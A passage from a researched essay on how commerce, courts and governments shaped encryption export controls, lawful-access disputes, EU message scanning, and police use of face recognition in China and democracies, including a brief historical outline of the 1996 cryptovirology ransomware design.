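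In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a chip called Clipper that manufacturers could put in telephones. It would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, much stronger than the export limit, but the government would be able to listen in. Each chip had a built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the phone sent the chip's serial number and a copy of that call's key encrypted with the built-in key. Agents with legal authority could use the serial number to get both halves of the built-in key and decrypt the call's key.

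In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design. The receiving phone checked the block with a 16-bit code, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on Blaze's test equipment. The callers would then have strong encryption that the agencies could not open.

Clipper probably would have failed without this discovery. Adoption was voluntary, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose keys the US government held. In a Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. The government ended up as the main buyer. Officials then turned to "key recovery", under which a company or another third party would keep spare keys for the police.

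### Bernstein and the free-speech claim

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had written. In 1992 the State Department told him the cipher was a munition. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, arguing that requiring a licence to publish source code (the human-readable form of a program) violated the First Amendment.

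The government replied that source code is functional, because a computer running it encrypts data whatever ideas its author meant to express. Judge Marilyn Patel rejected that argument in April 1996 and ruled that source code was speech. In further rulings over the next sixteen months, she found the licensing rules unconstitutional. A federal appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement for official permission before speaking, because officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

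But the ruling never became settled law. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the export rules before the rehearing took place. Other judges had ruled for the government. In 1996 a court in Washington rejected a claim by Phil Karn, an engineer who had permission to export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing the same code. In 1998 a judge in Ohio ruled against Peter Junger, a law professor, and an appeals court reversed that decision only in April 2000, after the rules had changed.

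### Whether commerce or the courts moved first

The following table lists the main changes to the export rules from 1996 onwards alongside the court cases, and includes the earlier deal on 40-bit keys. The descriptions of the rule changes come from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* and the regulations themselves.

| Date | Change in the rules | State of the litigation |
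|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for mass-market 40-bit software | No lawsuit yet |
| Late 1996 | Most commercial encryption moves from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list; 56-bit exports allowed if the firm promises key recovery | One judge has called source code speech; another has rejected Karn's claim |
| 1998 | 56-bit exports allowed without key recovery; stronger products for insurers, foreign subsidiaries of US firms and some others | Bernstein has won in the lower court; Junger has lost |
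| September 1999 to January 2000 | Any key length for most buyers after a technical review; published source code largely freed | An appeals court has ruled for Bernstein, then agreed to rehear the case |

Commercial pressure changed government policy before the courts did. Software companies won their first concession three years before Bernstein sued. The later exemptions, which no court had ordered, went to banks, insurers and American firms with offices abroad, all of which had payments or business secrets to protect. France followed a similar course without a comparable ruling forcing it to. It had restricted encryption even at home, but in January 1999 its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that anyone could use keys of up to 128 bits, partly to help electronic commerce.

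There were two separate commercial pressures, foreign sales and online shopping. American firms complained that foreign customers would buy elsewhere, and estimated the loss at tens of billions of dollars. They had every reason to exaggerate, and the National Academies panel could establish only that the loss was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Online shopping needed strong encryption at both ends of a purchase, including in the buyer's browser, so a bank in Ohio was worse off if its customer in Madrid had weak software. The pressure from online shopping grew very quickly after 1994 and fits the timing better, since exporters had been complaining for years before that with modest results.

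Both complaints became harder to dismiss because unilateral controls were weak. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish researcher, needed no permission from Washington to write SSH, which became a standard tool for logging in to distant computers. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. Allied governments coordinated some limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, but they could not recall software already on the internet.

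Published knowledge made all of this possible, since foreign firms and hobbyists could build strong encryption products from journal articles. But publication was not enough by itself, because public-key cryptography had been in print for twenty years before the government conceded much.

The courts' influence is clearest in the part of the January 2000 rules that let people post publicly available source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein was not selling anything, and banks had little need for such a rule, although open-source developers certainly did. The litigation may also have hurried the government's final retreat on export controls, which officials announced four months after the appeals court's decision. But by then a bill to free encryption exports had more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives. The administration may have been more afraid of losing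 in Congress than in court, though the dates alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the new rules to a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. They were not neutral observers, since both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and presented the paper as the outcome of seven years' work to improve conditions for Sun's products. New America gives more credit to a coalition of industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts. Because the companies and the civil libertarians were helping one another, it is harder to determine how much each contributed.

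The Pentagon offered another explanation for the looser rules. At the press conference announcing them, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said that the national security establishment strongly supported them and that "we created the first draft of this strategy". Chalmers, who reported this for a technology news service, was suspicious because strong encryption threatened the NSA's surveillance. Hamre may have been presenting a defeat as a choice. Still, the armed forces relied on commercial software and wanted it to be secure, and the agencies kept their technical review of products before export.

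### Crypto AG and control by the supplier

Intelligence agencies can control encryption without export law if they own the supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the arrangement in 2020, using the CIA's internal history.

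The NSA helped to design the ciphers. Some machines produced output that looked random and could pass customers' tests but had patterns that NSA analysts could exploit, while a few favoured governments received secure versions. By the CIA's account, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from these machines. Iran jailed one of the company's salesmen, who had not known about the rigging, for nine months. The BND then sold its share in the early 1990s, partly from fear of exposure, while the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

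Reading another government's cables is spying and need not involve force, but the cables were sometimes about using force. In the 1970s, South American dictatorships used Crypto AG machines to coordinate Operation Condor, in which they hunted down and murdered one another's exiled opponents. The machines hid these plans from nearly everyone except the United States and West Germany, which could read the messages.

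Crypto AG's customers did not know that the company was a chokepoint, whereas listeners to German radio in 1933 could tell that the stations had changed hands. Published ciphers make deception like Crypto AG's harder because outsiders can study them, but a firm can still hide a flaw in how its product uses a sound cipher.

### Ransomware

Criminals found a way to use strong encryption for coercion. In 1989 someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks containing a program that hid or scrambled file names and demanded payment. The program used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so experts could take it apart and undo the damage. Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out how a better attacker could avoid this weakness. In 1996 they described the method in *Cryptovirology*, a security conference paper, and built a working demonstration.

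Their attack uses both kinds of encryption:

1. The attacker creates a key pair and puts only the public key in the malicious program.
2. On the victim's computer, the program makes up a fresh key and scrambles the files with it.
3. It scrambles that fresh key with the attacker's public key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the scrambled key to the attacker, who unlocks it in return for a ransom.

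Taking the program apart no longer helps, because it never contained the private key. Young and Yung also foresaw that extortionists might demand electronic money. The necessary encryption was available long before large-scale ransomware took off around 2013, after Bitcoin had given criminals a practical way to collect payment from strangers.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $820 million in 2025, although the number of attacks gangs claimed rose by half in 2025. The harm goes beyond the ransoms. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the United States. Its parent company paid $22 million and still put its own costs at more than $2 billion.

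Criminals could have built ransomware without the looser export rules, because the encryption methods were in public journals and extortion gangs would not have applied for export licences. Nearly all encryption still protects ordinary things like web pages, payments and messages, so ransomware does not show that encryption as a whole has shifted toward coercive use. As with Zyklon B, though, the small remainder has done a great deal of damage.

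### The argument over access

Police say that encryption now shields people they have legal authority to investigate. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the British government's argument that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car and that "the online world is no different". Evidence from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, supports the complaint. French and Dutch police broke into the network in 2020, and Europol counted more than 6,500 arrests over the following three years. Child protection groups add that encryption prevents companies from seeing and reporting abuse. Reports to the main American clearing house fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of that drop came from grouping related reports, but the clearing house also cited the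 spread of end-to-end encryption.

Security researchers mostly accept that police lose evidence to encryption, but they object that nobody knows how to build an entrance that only the police can use. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and colleagues, several of whom had fought Clipper, argued that access systems add complexity, which makes flaws harder to find, and concentrate keys in one place that hostile intelligence services will attack. A company that gives access to one government will find it hard to refuse the next. On this view, comparing such access to a house search is misleading, because a search warrant lets police enter one house without requiring builders to keep copies of every key.

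Outsiders have gained access to wiretap systems. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got into US telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials at the US cybersecurity agency then advised people to use encrypted messaging, although the government's own police had complained about it for thirty years.

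In 2018 two GCHQ officials proposed a narrower approach, in which a messaging company would silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, leaving the encryption intact. But the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and if it could do that to one user, it could do it to all of them.

I think most readers of the evidence would agree that the researchers have the stronger technical argument, but it does not settle every case. Apple has held the keys to most people's cloud backups for years, and no known catastrophe has followed. It is also fair to ask what a government should do about evidence it loses to encryption. One answer is to hack particular suspects' devices, as the police did with EncroChat. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, noted that agencies expected commercial cryptography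 to deprive them of sources, yet even the attacks of 2001 did not bring back the old export controls.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' iCloud data and can hand over that data when a court orders it. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature leaves the keys for backups, photos and most other data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly issued Apple a technical capability notice, ordering it to be able to provide such data from users anywhere in the world. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants but does not itself authorise surveillance. It can require the company to remove its own encryption, and it bars the company from revealing that the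 notice exists. Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain and took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

At first, American pressure achieved more than the lawsuit did. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. That October the *Financial Times* reported a new order, which applied only to British users (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. In the 1990s, foreign competition had limited what one government could do alone. In this case a foreign government limited what Britain could do, but only on behalf of its own citizens.

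On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny it because they said doing so would damage national security. The judges did not believe that hostile actors would learn much from official confirmation that newspapers had not already reported. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

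The ruling left the notice in force and its contents secret. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026), Apple disputes whether the law lets ministers regulate which security features a company may offer. New users in Britain still cannot turn on the stronger iCloud protection, and Apple has said that existing users will eventually have to turn it off. The government says the notice only preserves help that Apple has given police for years. That may be true of standard iCloud accounts, but the notice takes protection away from users who had chosen the stronger setting.

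### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law requiring messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. The draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning, where software checks messages on the user's device before they are encrypted. The Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

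The remaining dispute is mainly about messages that companies can already read. A temporary law, which the EU renewed in July 2026, lets services scan these messages voluntarily and exempts encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that scan messages this way. The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent, and at least nine of them want it to cover new images and the grooming of children as well as known images. The Parliament wants searches only of particular suspects, with prior approval, and only for known material, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026).

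Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages, which seemed safe until the last week of November. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, then published a leaked proposal by Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning by choice. The change would not require companies to scan, and a company that sells privacy would have little reason to volunteer, but one under political pressure to act against child abuse might.

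Campaigners on both sides pressed for action that week. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has campaigned against the law for years, publicised a letter from nearly 600 scientists who want the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

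Courts matter here even though no one has sued yet. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, says the Parliament is holding out because judges would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. She has an interest in saying so, but the threat gives her side some leverage, and no software company had to pay for it. Negotiators hope to finish at a session scheduled for 8 December 2026. If they fail, the temporary law, with its exemption for encrypted messages, will remain in force until 3 April 2028.

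## Face recognition in China: what government purchasing did

Banks and online shops gave software companies a commercial reason to fight the American controls on encryption. Chinese makers of face recognition also sell to banks and shops, but police forces are among their most important customers. A police contract brings in money, and it can also give a company access to video of millions of people going about their lives, which the company would struggle to collect for itself.

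### How the software matches a face

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. The first finds a face in an image. The second, a neural network trained on many photographs, converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The third compares two templates and produces a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. Two photographs of the same person always differ a little in light, angle or expression, so the software cannot require an exact match. It reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses.

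To unlock, a phone compares its owner's face with one stored template. Police who want to name a stranger need a database of enrolled images, such as identity-card photographs, and software that compares the stranger's face with all of them. According to a test report by Britain's national measurement laboratory (NPL, 2025), if the stranger is in the database, a good system puts the right person at or near the top of its list of candidates. If the stranger is not there, nobody in the database should score above the threshold for a match. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police want but also produces more false matches.

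The best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 per cent of searches through 12 million police mugshots. Those photographs had standard lighting and showed people facing the camera. Accuracy falls sharply without such conditions, as when a street camera films people in the rain, at night or from the side.

Developers deal with this by training the network on many varied pictures of each person. In 2014, researchers at Facebook greatly improved accuracy by using 800 to 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people. Few companies have a social network, but a police force with thousands of cameras has similar material. A company that improves its software with police video can then sell the improved version to a supermarket. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens in China by measuring how much surveillance video each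 police agency could collect. Companies whose contracts came with a lot of data later developed significantly more commercial software than those with little, so the money alone doesn't explain how police contracts affect a firm.

### Police purchases after unrest

The same three economists and a fourth, Andrew Kao, then asked whether the Chinese government and its face recognition industry strengthen each other. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three kinds of records:

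- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports
- nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of which were between face recognition companies and the police or other security agencies
- the software releases and major upgrades that Chinese companies must register with the industry ministry

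In one of these contracts, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers tracked each prefecture, usually a city and the countryside around it, by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the number of police contracts for face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters.

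Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the police bought the software to use it, not for show.

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using news reports, which Chinese censorship could distort. They say that the censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, gave very similar counts. A harder problem is that unrest and police purchases could rise together for some other reason. For instance, a fast-growing city may have both more land disputes and a richer police force. The researchers controlled for local income, population and government revenue, but they could not measure everything that might matter.

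### Weather as an instrumental variable

They therefore used the weather as a natural experiment, much as the study of Rwandan radio used hills. The weather served as an instrumental variable, which means it affects the suspected cause (protests) and can affect the outcome (police purchases of software) only through that cause. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home in one city while a march goes ahead in a similar city that stays dry. If police in the dry city then buy more software, the march is a plausible reason.

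To estimate how much unrest affects police purchases, researchers divide the extra contracts that follow dry weather by the extra protests. If dry weather leads to two extra protests, and those lead to one extra contract, each protest accounts for half a contract. With data on many cities, researchers first predict unrest from the weather, then compare police purchases with the predicted unrest instead of the actual unrest. This excludes differences in unrest that come from local wealth or politics.

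Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They included unrest elsewhere because rain can only stop a protest if one was planned. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to keep only the combinations that predicted unrest. The most useful predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

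Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more police purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice as large as in the simple comparison. But the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different random divisions was 0.24. The evidence that unrest causes purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence that the simple comparison understates the effect.

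This assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest, but storms can also destroy cameras, or ruin a harvest and so reduce tax revenue. Controlling for income and revenue did not change the result. If the police were simply replacing damaged equipment, weather should have predicted purchases even without unrest elsewhere, but it did not.

### Whether the technology reduced unrest

Police buy face recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked if weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in places where the police already had more of the technology.

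Increasing the police's stock of face recognition software by one standard deviation reduced the effect on unrest of weather that favors it by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

Although the weather in this test was a matter of chance, the amount of technology was not, and prefectures whose police bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways that discouraged protest. Face recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not significantly reduce unrest, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run local governments have fewer protests anyway. Past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result either. Informers and detentions might, but the researchers had no measure of them. The estimate is also imprecise, and two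 of its four versions narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. It is reasonable to believe that the technology helped the police prevent some unrest, but the figure of "a quarter" is not exact.

How it helps is also uncertain. Beraja and colleagues mention anecdotes of coercive uses, in which police identified new faces at a protest, tracked people they considered suspicious or discouraged others from joining.

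### From police contracts to commercial products

The other half of the argument is about what the purchases did for the companies. Beraja and colleagues called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that they inferred this motive from the timing. Some of these contracts were probably routine.

Two years after its first politically motivated contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for governments. The rest had no clear customer. Companies that won contracts had not been producing software any faster beforehand.

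A company that wins police work after a protest may have unusually good political connections. To allow for this, the researchers compared such companies with others whose first contract came from a different public body, such as a hospital, in a place with as much unrest. The companies with police contracts still produced about ten more products. The gap fell to four, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, since the money is part of what a contract provides. When they made the same adjustment but used the weather to predict unrest, the gap was also about four, but statistically significant. An effect between four and ten products seems plausible.

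These are counts of products, most of which Beraja and colleagues describe as small inventions. They used a computer program with a median accuracy of 72 per cent to sort the products by intended customer, so the split between commercial and government software is rough.

Repression added to the demand for face recognition, but the industry seems to have benefited more from the police sales themselves than from the political motive behind them. Police contracts that followed quiet periods increased commercial software nearly as much as those that followed unrest. A police force that bought the same system to catch thieves would probably have helped the company about as much.

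Winning a politically motivated police contract also raised the chance that a company would start exporting by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, which the researchers describe as a tripling. This is their weakest result. Only 1 per cent of the companies with such contracts, roughly a dozen at most, exported anything between 2014 and 2021. An increase of more than three points is hard to reconcile with that 1 per cent, unless it comes from the extra weight the calculation gives to companies with many subsidiaries.

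Beraja and colleagues conclude that the government's demand for control and the industry's growth can sustain each other. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. They also do not think the cycle is inevitable, because an autocratic government can scare off innovators by seizing their property. They suggest imperial Germany's chemical industry as an earlier example, although that industry had grown by selling dyes before the army became a major customer. Their data cover only face recognition, so they cannot tell whether police contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

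### Who exports surveillance AI and who buys it

Beraja, Kao and the same two colleagues also studied international sales of surveillance AI, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They searched company announcements and news reports for these sales, and the April 2025 version includes 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies made 238 deals with buyers in 83 countries, and American companies made 211 with buyers in 57.

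The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 and 2.4. The researchers still found that China sold surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies after accounting for the buyer's wealth, its distance from China and China's exports of other advanced technology. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the products suited these governments better, cost less or came with a hidden subsidy from Beijing.

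Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal with a Chinese company rose by 7 to 10 percentage points that year, but did not rise one or two years later. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. Because these figures are yearly, unlike the quarterly records from inside China, they cannot show whether the unrest or the purchase came first.

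Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their electoral institutions between the mid-2000s and about 2020. But a ruler who has decided to stay in power may buy cameras, harass the opposition and take over newspapers at the same time, and elections would get worse even if the cameras had no effect. Beraja and colleagues favour this explanation, that both the purchases and the decline resulted from a move towards tighter control. It is consistent with the rise in imports of Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Purchases of American surveillance AI also went with a similar decline, which fits the same explanation, although that estimate is less precise.

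Among these countries, one of the 21 that had bought more Chinese AI than the median during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. With so few countries, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The paper suggests that China's exports may create more autocracies, which is possible but unproven.

The trade figures roughly fit the view that institutions, rather than technology, decide how people use a device. Companies sold similar products to very different governments, but only in the less democratic ones did purchases rise with unrest and coincide with electoral decline. The evidence is incomplete because the figures cover what governments bought but not how the police used it.

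The figures stop in 2021, and the market has since widened beyond cameras. In September 2025 a large leak of internal documents showed that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had sold Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar systems for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. Dergacheva (2026) writes in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* that the main danger of AI under authoritarian governments is "the ability to suppress any protest". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from China, where a large increase in police technology weakened one cause of unrest by about a quarter. Foreign buyers may get weaker results, since they buy the software without China's police force or records.

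### Errors, evasion and enforcement

Some political scientists doubt that AI gives autocrats as much control as people assume. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting threats leaves a ruler with a "calibration dilemma" about where to set the threshold.

In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 1,000 would organise a protest if they could. With a low threshold, the system might find 900 of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the other residents, or about 100,000 people. With a high threshold, it might wrongly flag only 1,000 people but find only 300 of the organisers. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but because organisers are so rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

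Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two settings. Beijing judges local officials on whether they keep order, so they apply controls broadly. When the public reacts angrily, Beijing loosens the controls until the next sensitive moment. The paper's main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. After nearly three years of strict controls, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation.

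The example supports them only in part. People were angry about lockdowns, and would have been even if the tracking software had never made a mistake. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but according to news reports at the time, police used phone data and cameras to trace some of the demonstrators afterwards.

False alarms do not always harm a government much, either. In Xinjiang, in the north-west, the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to a leaked official bulletin, in one week of June 2017 a data system flagged about 24,000 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them for "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. The dilemma exists only if people who are wrongly flagged can make trouble for the government, and a heavily policed minority often cannot. *AI-tocracy*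 offers little evidence on this case, because its main analysis leaves out contracts with provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

The argument also applies better to prediction than to identification. Predicting who will protest next month is hard, and police may never learn whether the prediction was right. Identifying a person in a clear photograph is much easier, and an officer can check the answer by asking for an identity card.

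Censorship software has a separate weakness. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In an experiment with Chinese data, Yang found that the software became less accurate where there had been more censorship, and that accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they believed. Posts from foreign platforms could fill part of the gap, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that those posts may not contain anything like the coded language of Chinese social media. Face recognition hardly has this problem, because fear doesn't change people's faces, though people can wear masks.

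Rulers may gain from surveillance that works badly, as long as people believe it works. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a summary of the article by Anastasopoulos and Lian, calls this a "panopticon bluff", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. If the belief keeps people at home, unrest falls whether or not the cameras could have identified anyone. Such belief could explain part of the fall in unrest that Beraja and colleagues found. If so, the effect might shrink as people learned what the cameras miss.

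Someone also has to act on what the software finds, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that the people a regime relies on for coercion can shirk, disobey or defect. In China, control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. The drop in police hiring after purchases of face recognition suggests that software can replace some of this labour. However, it replaced patrols more than desk work, and breaking up a march still requires officers on the street.

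### Purchases for ordinary policing

Chinese police also buy surveillance equipment to deal with ordinary crime, and it seems to help. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with more surveillance cameras, especially crime in public view. It too used an instrumental variable, the presence of camera manufacturers in a city before the cameras went up, assuming that cities with a local manufacturer installed more of them. This instrument is less convincing than the weather, because a city that makes cameras may also have better jobs and a richer government, which could reduce crime in other ways.

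*Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, an earlier version by the same researchers, Feng, Ma and colleagues, links the cameras to greater satisfaction with the government, a stronger sense of security and longer working hours, especially for women. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, which draws on procurement records from 2013 to 2017 and a national survey, also finds that residents felt safer where local governments spent more on cameras. The benefit went mainly to locals. Migrants from other parts of China felt safer only if they had strong social ties, especially in their neighbourhood, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*.

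These studies are about cameras in general, not face recognition, and people in an autocracy may hesitate to criticize the government in a survey. Still, many residents probably do welcome the cameras, so surveillance may strengthen the government through approval as well as fear. Police chiefs who buy a system after a riot can also truthfully justify it as a way to catch burglars.

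## Face recognition in democracies: bans, exemptions and widening use

Police in Europe and the United States use much the same kind of face recognition software as police in China, but courts, legislators and ordinary citizens have more power to restrict them. Four attempts to restrict face recognition differ in what they forbid and who can enforce them. San Francisco banned its own departments from using the software. Illinois lets people sue companies that scan their faces without consent. In 2020, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled on a claim by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, against South Wales Police. The European Union restricted some uses in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence.

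| | Rule | Who can enforce it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ordinance, 2019 | City departments may not use face recognition or information obtained from it | People affected, who can ask a court for an order | Businesses, residents and federal agencies |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, 2008 | Companies need written consent to collect a scan of a person's face | The person scanned, who can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the breach was reckless or deliberate | Government bodies and their contractors; many financial firms |
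| *Bridges*, 2020 | Police need clear limits on whom they search for and where, and must check the software for bias | People affected, through judicial review | The ruling leaves police to write the limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, from February 2025 | No live face identification by police in public places; no face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of the web or camera footage | National regulators, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | Live searches for certain victims, threats and suspects; all military, defence and national security systems |

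### City bans

San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to ban the city's use of face recognition, and more than a dozen American cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. The supervisors had to amend the ordinance within months because it had also outlawed city-owned phones that unlock by recognising the user's face.

Police mostly seem to have obeyed the bans. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them since the ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had obtained at least 13 searches after their city's ban. In New York, which had no ban and roughly ten times San Francisco's population, officers requested 9,850 searches in 2019 alone. A few unreported searches in the cities with bans could not account for that difference.

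San Francisco's police had only tested face recognition software and were not using it when the supervisors voted to ban it, so the ban probably did more to prevent police use than to end it. A ban would have been harder to pass and to keep in a city whose detectives relied on the software.

The New Orleans city council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in murders, it replaced the ban with rules that let police use the technology to search for suspects in violent crimes. *Politico* examined about a year of searches under the new rules. Officers made 15 valid requests, which produced six matches, three of them wrong, and one arrest. Meanwhile, the police were receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 face recognition cameras around the city. The council had not approved these alerts, and the police department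 did not report them to the council, although the rules required it to. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the *Washington Post* published a story about them.

Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of face recognition to American police in 2020, but the wariness of that year passed quickly. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology in 2021, and a year later allowed it for listed purposes, with software that had scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in federal tests.

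### Illinois and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching pictures with links to the pages they came from, which often give the person's name. When the *New York Times* revealed the company's methods in January 2020, Clearview had about three billion photographs, and hundreds of police agencies and some shops and banks had tried its service.

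The Illinois law caused problems for Clearview because people could sue under it without waiting for a regulator. In 2019 the state's supreme court had ruled that they did not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, over software that suggested names for people in photographs, and later shut the system down.

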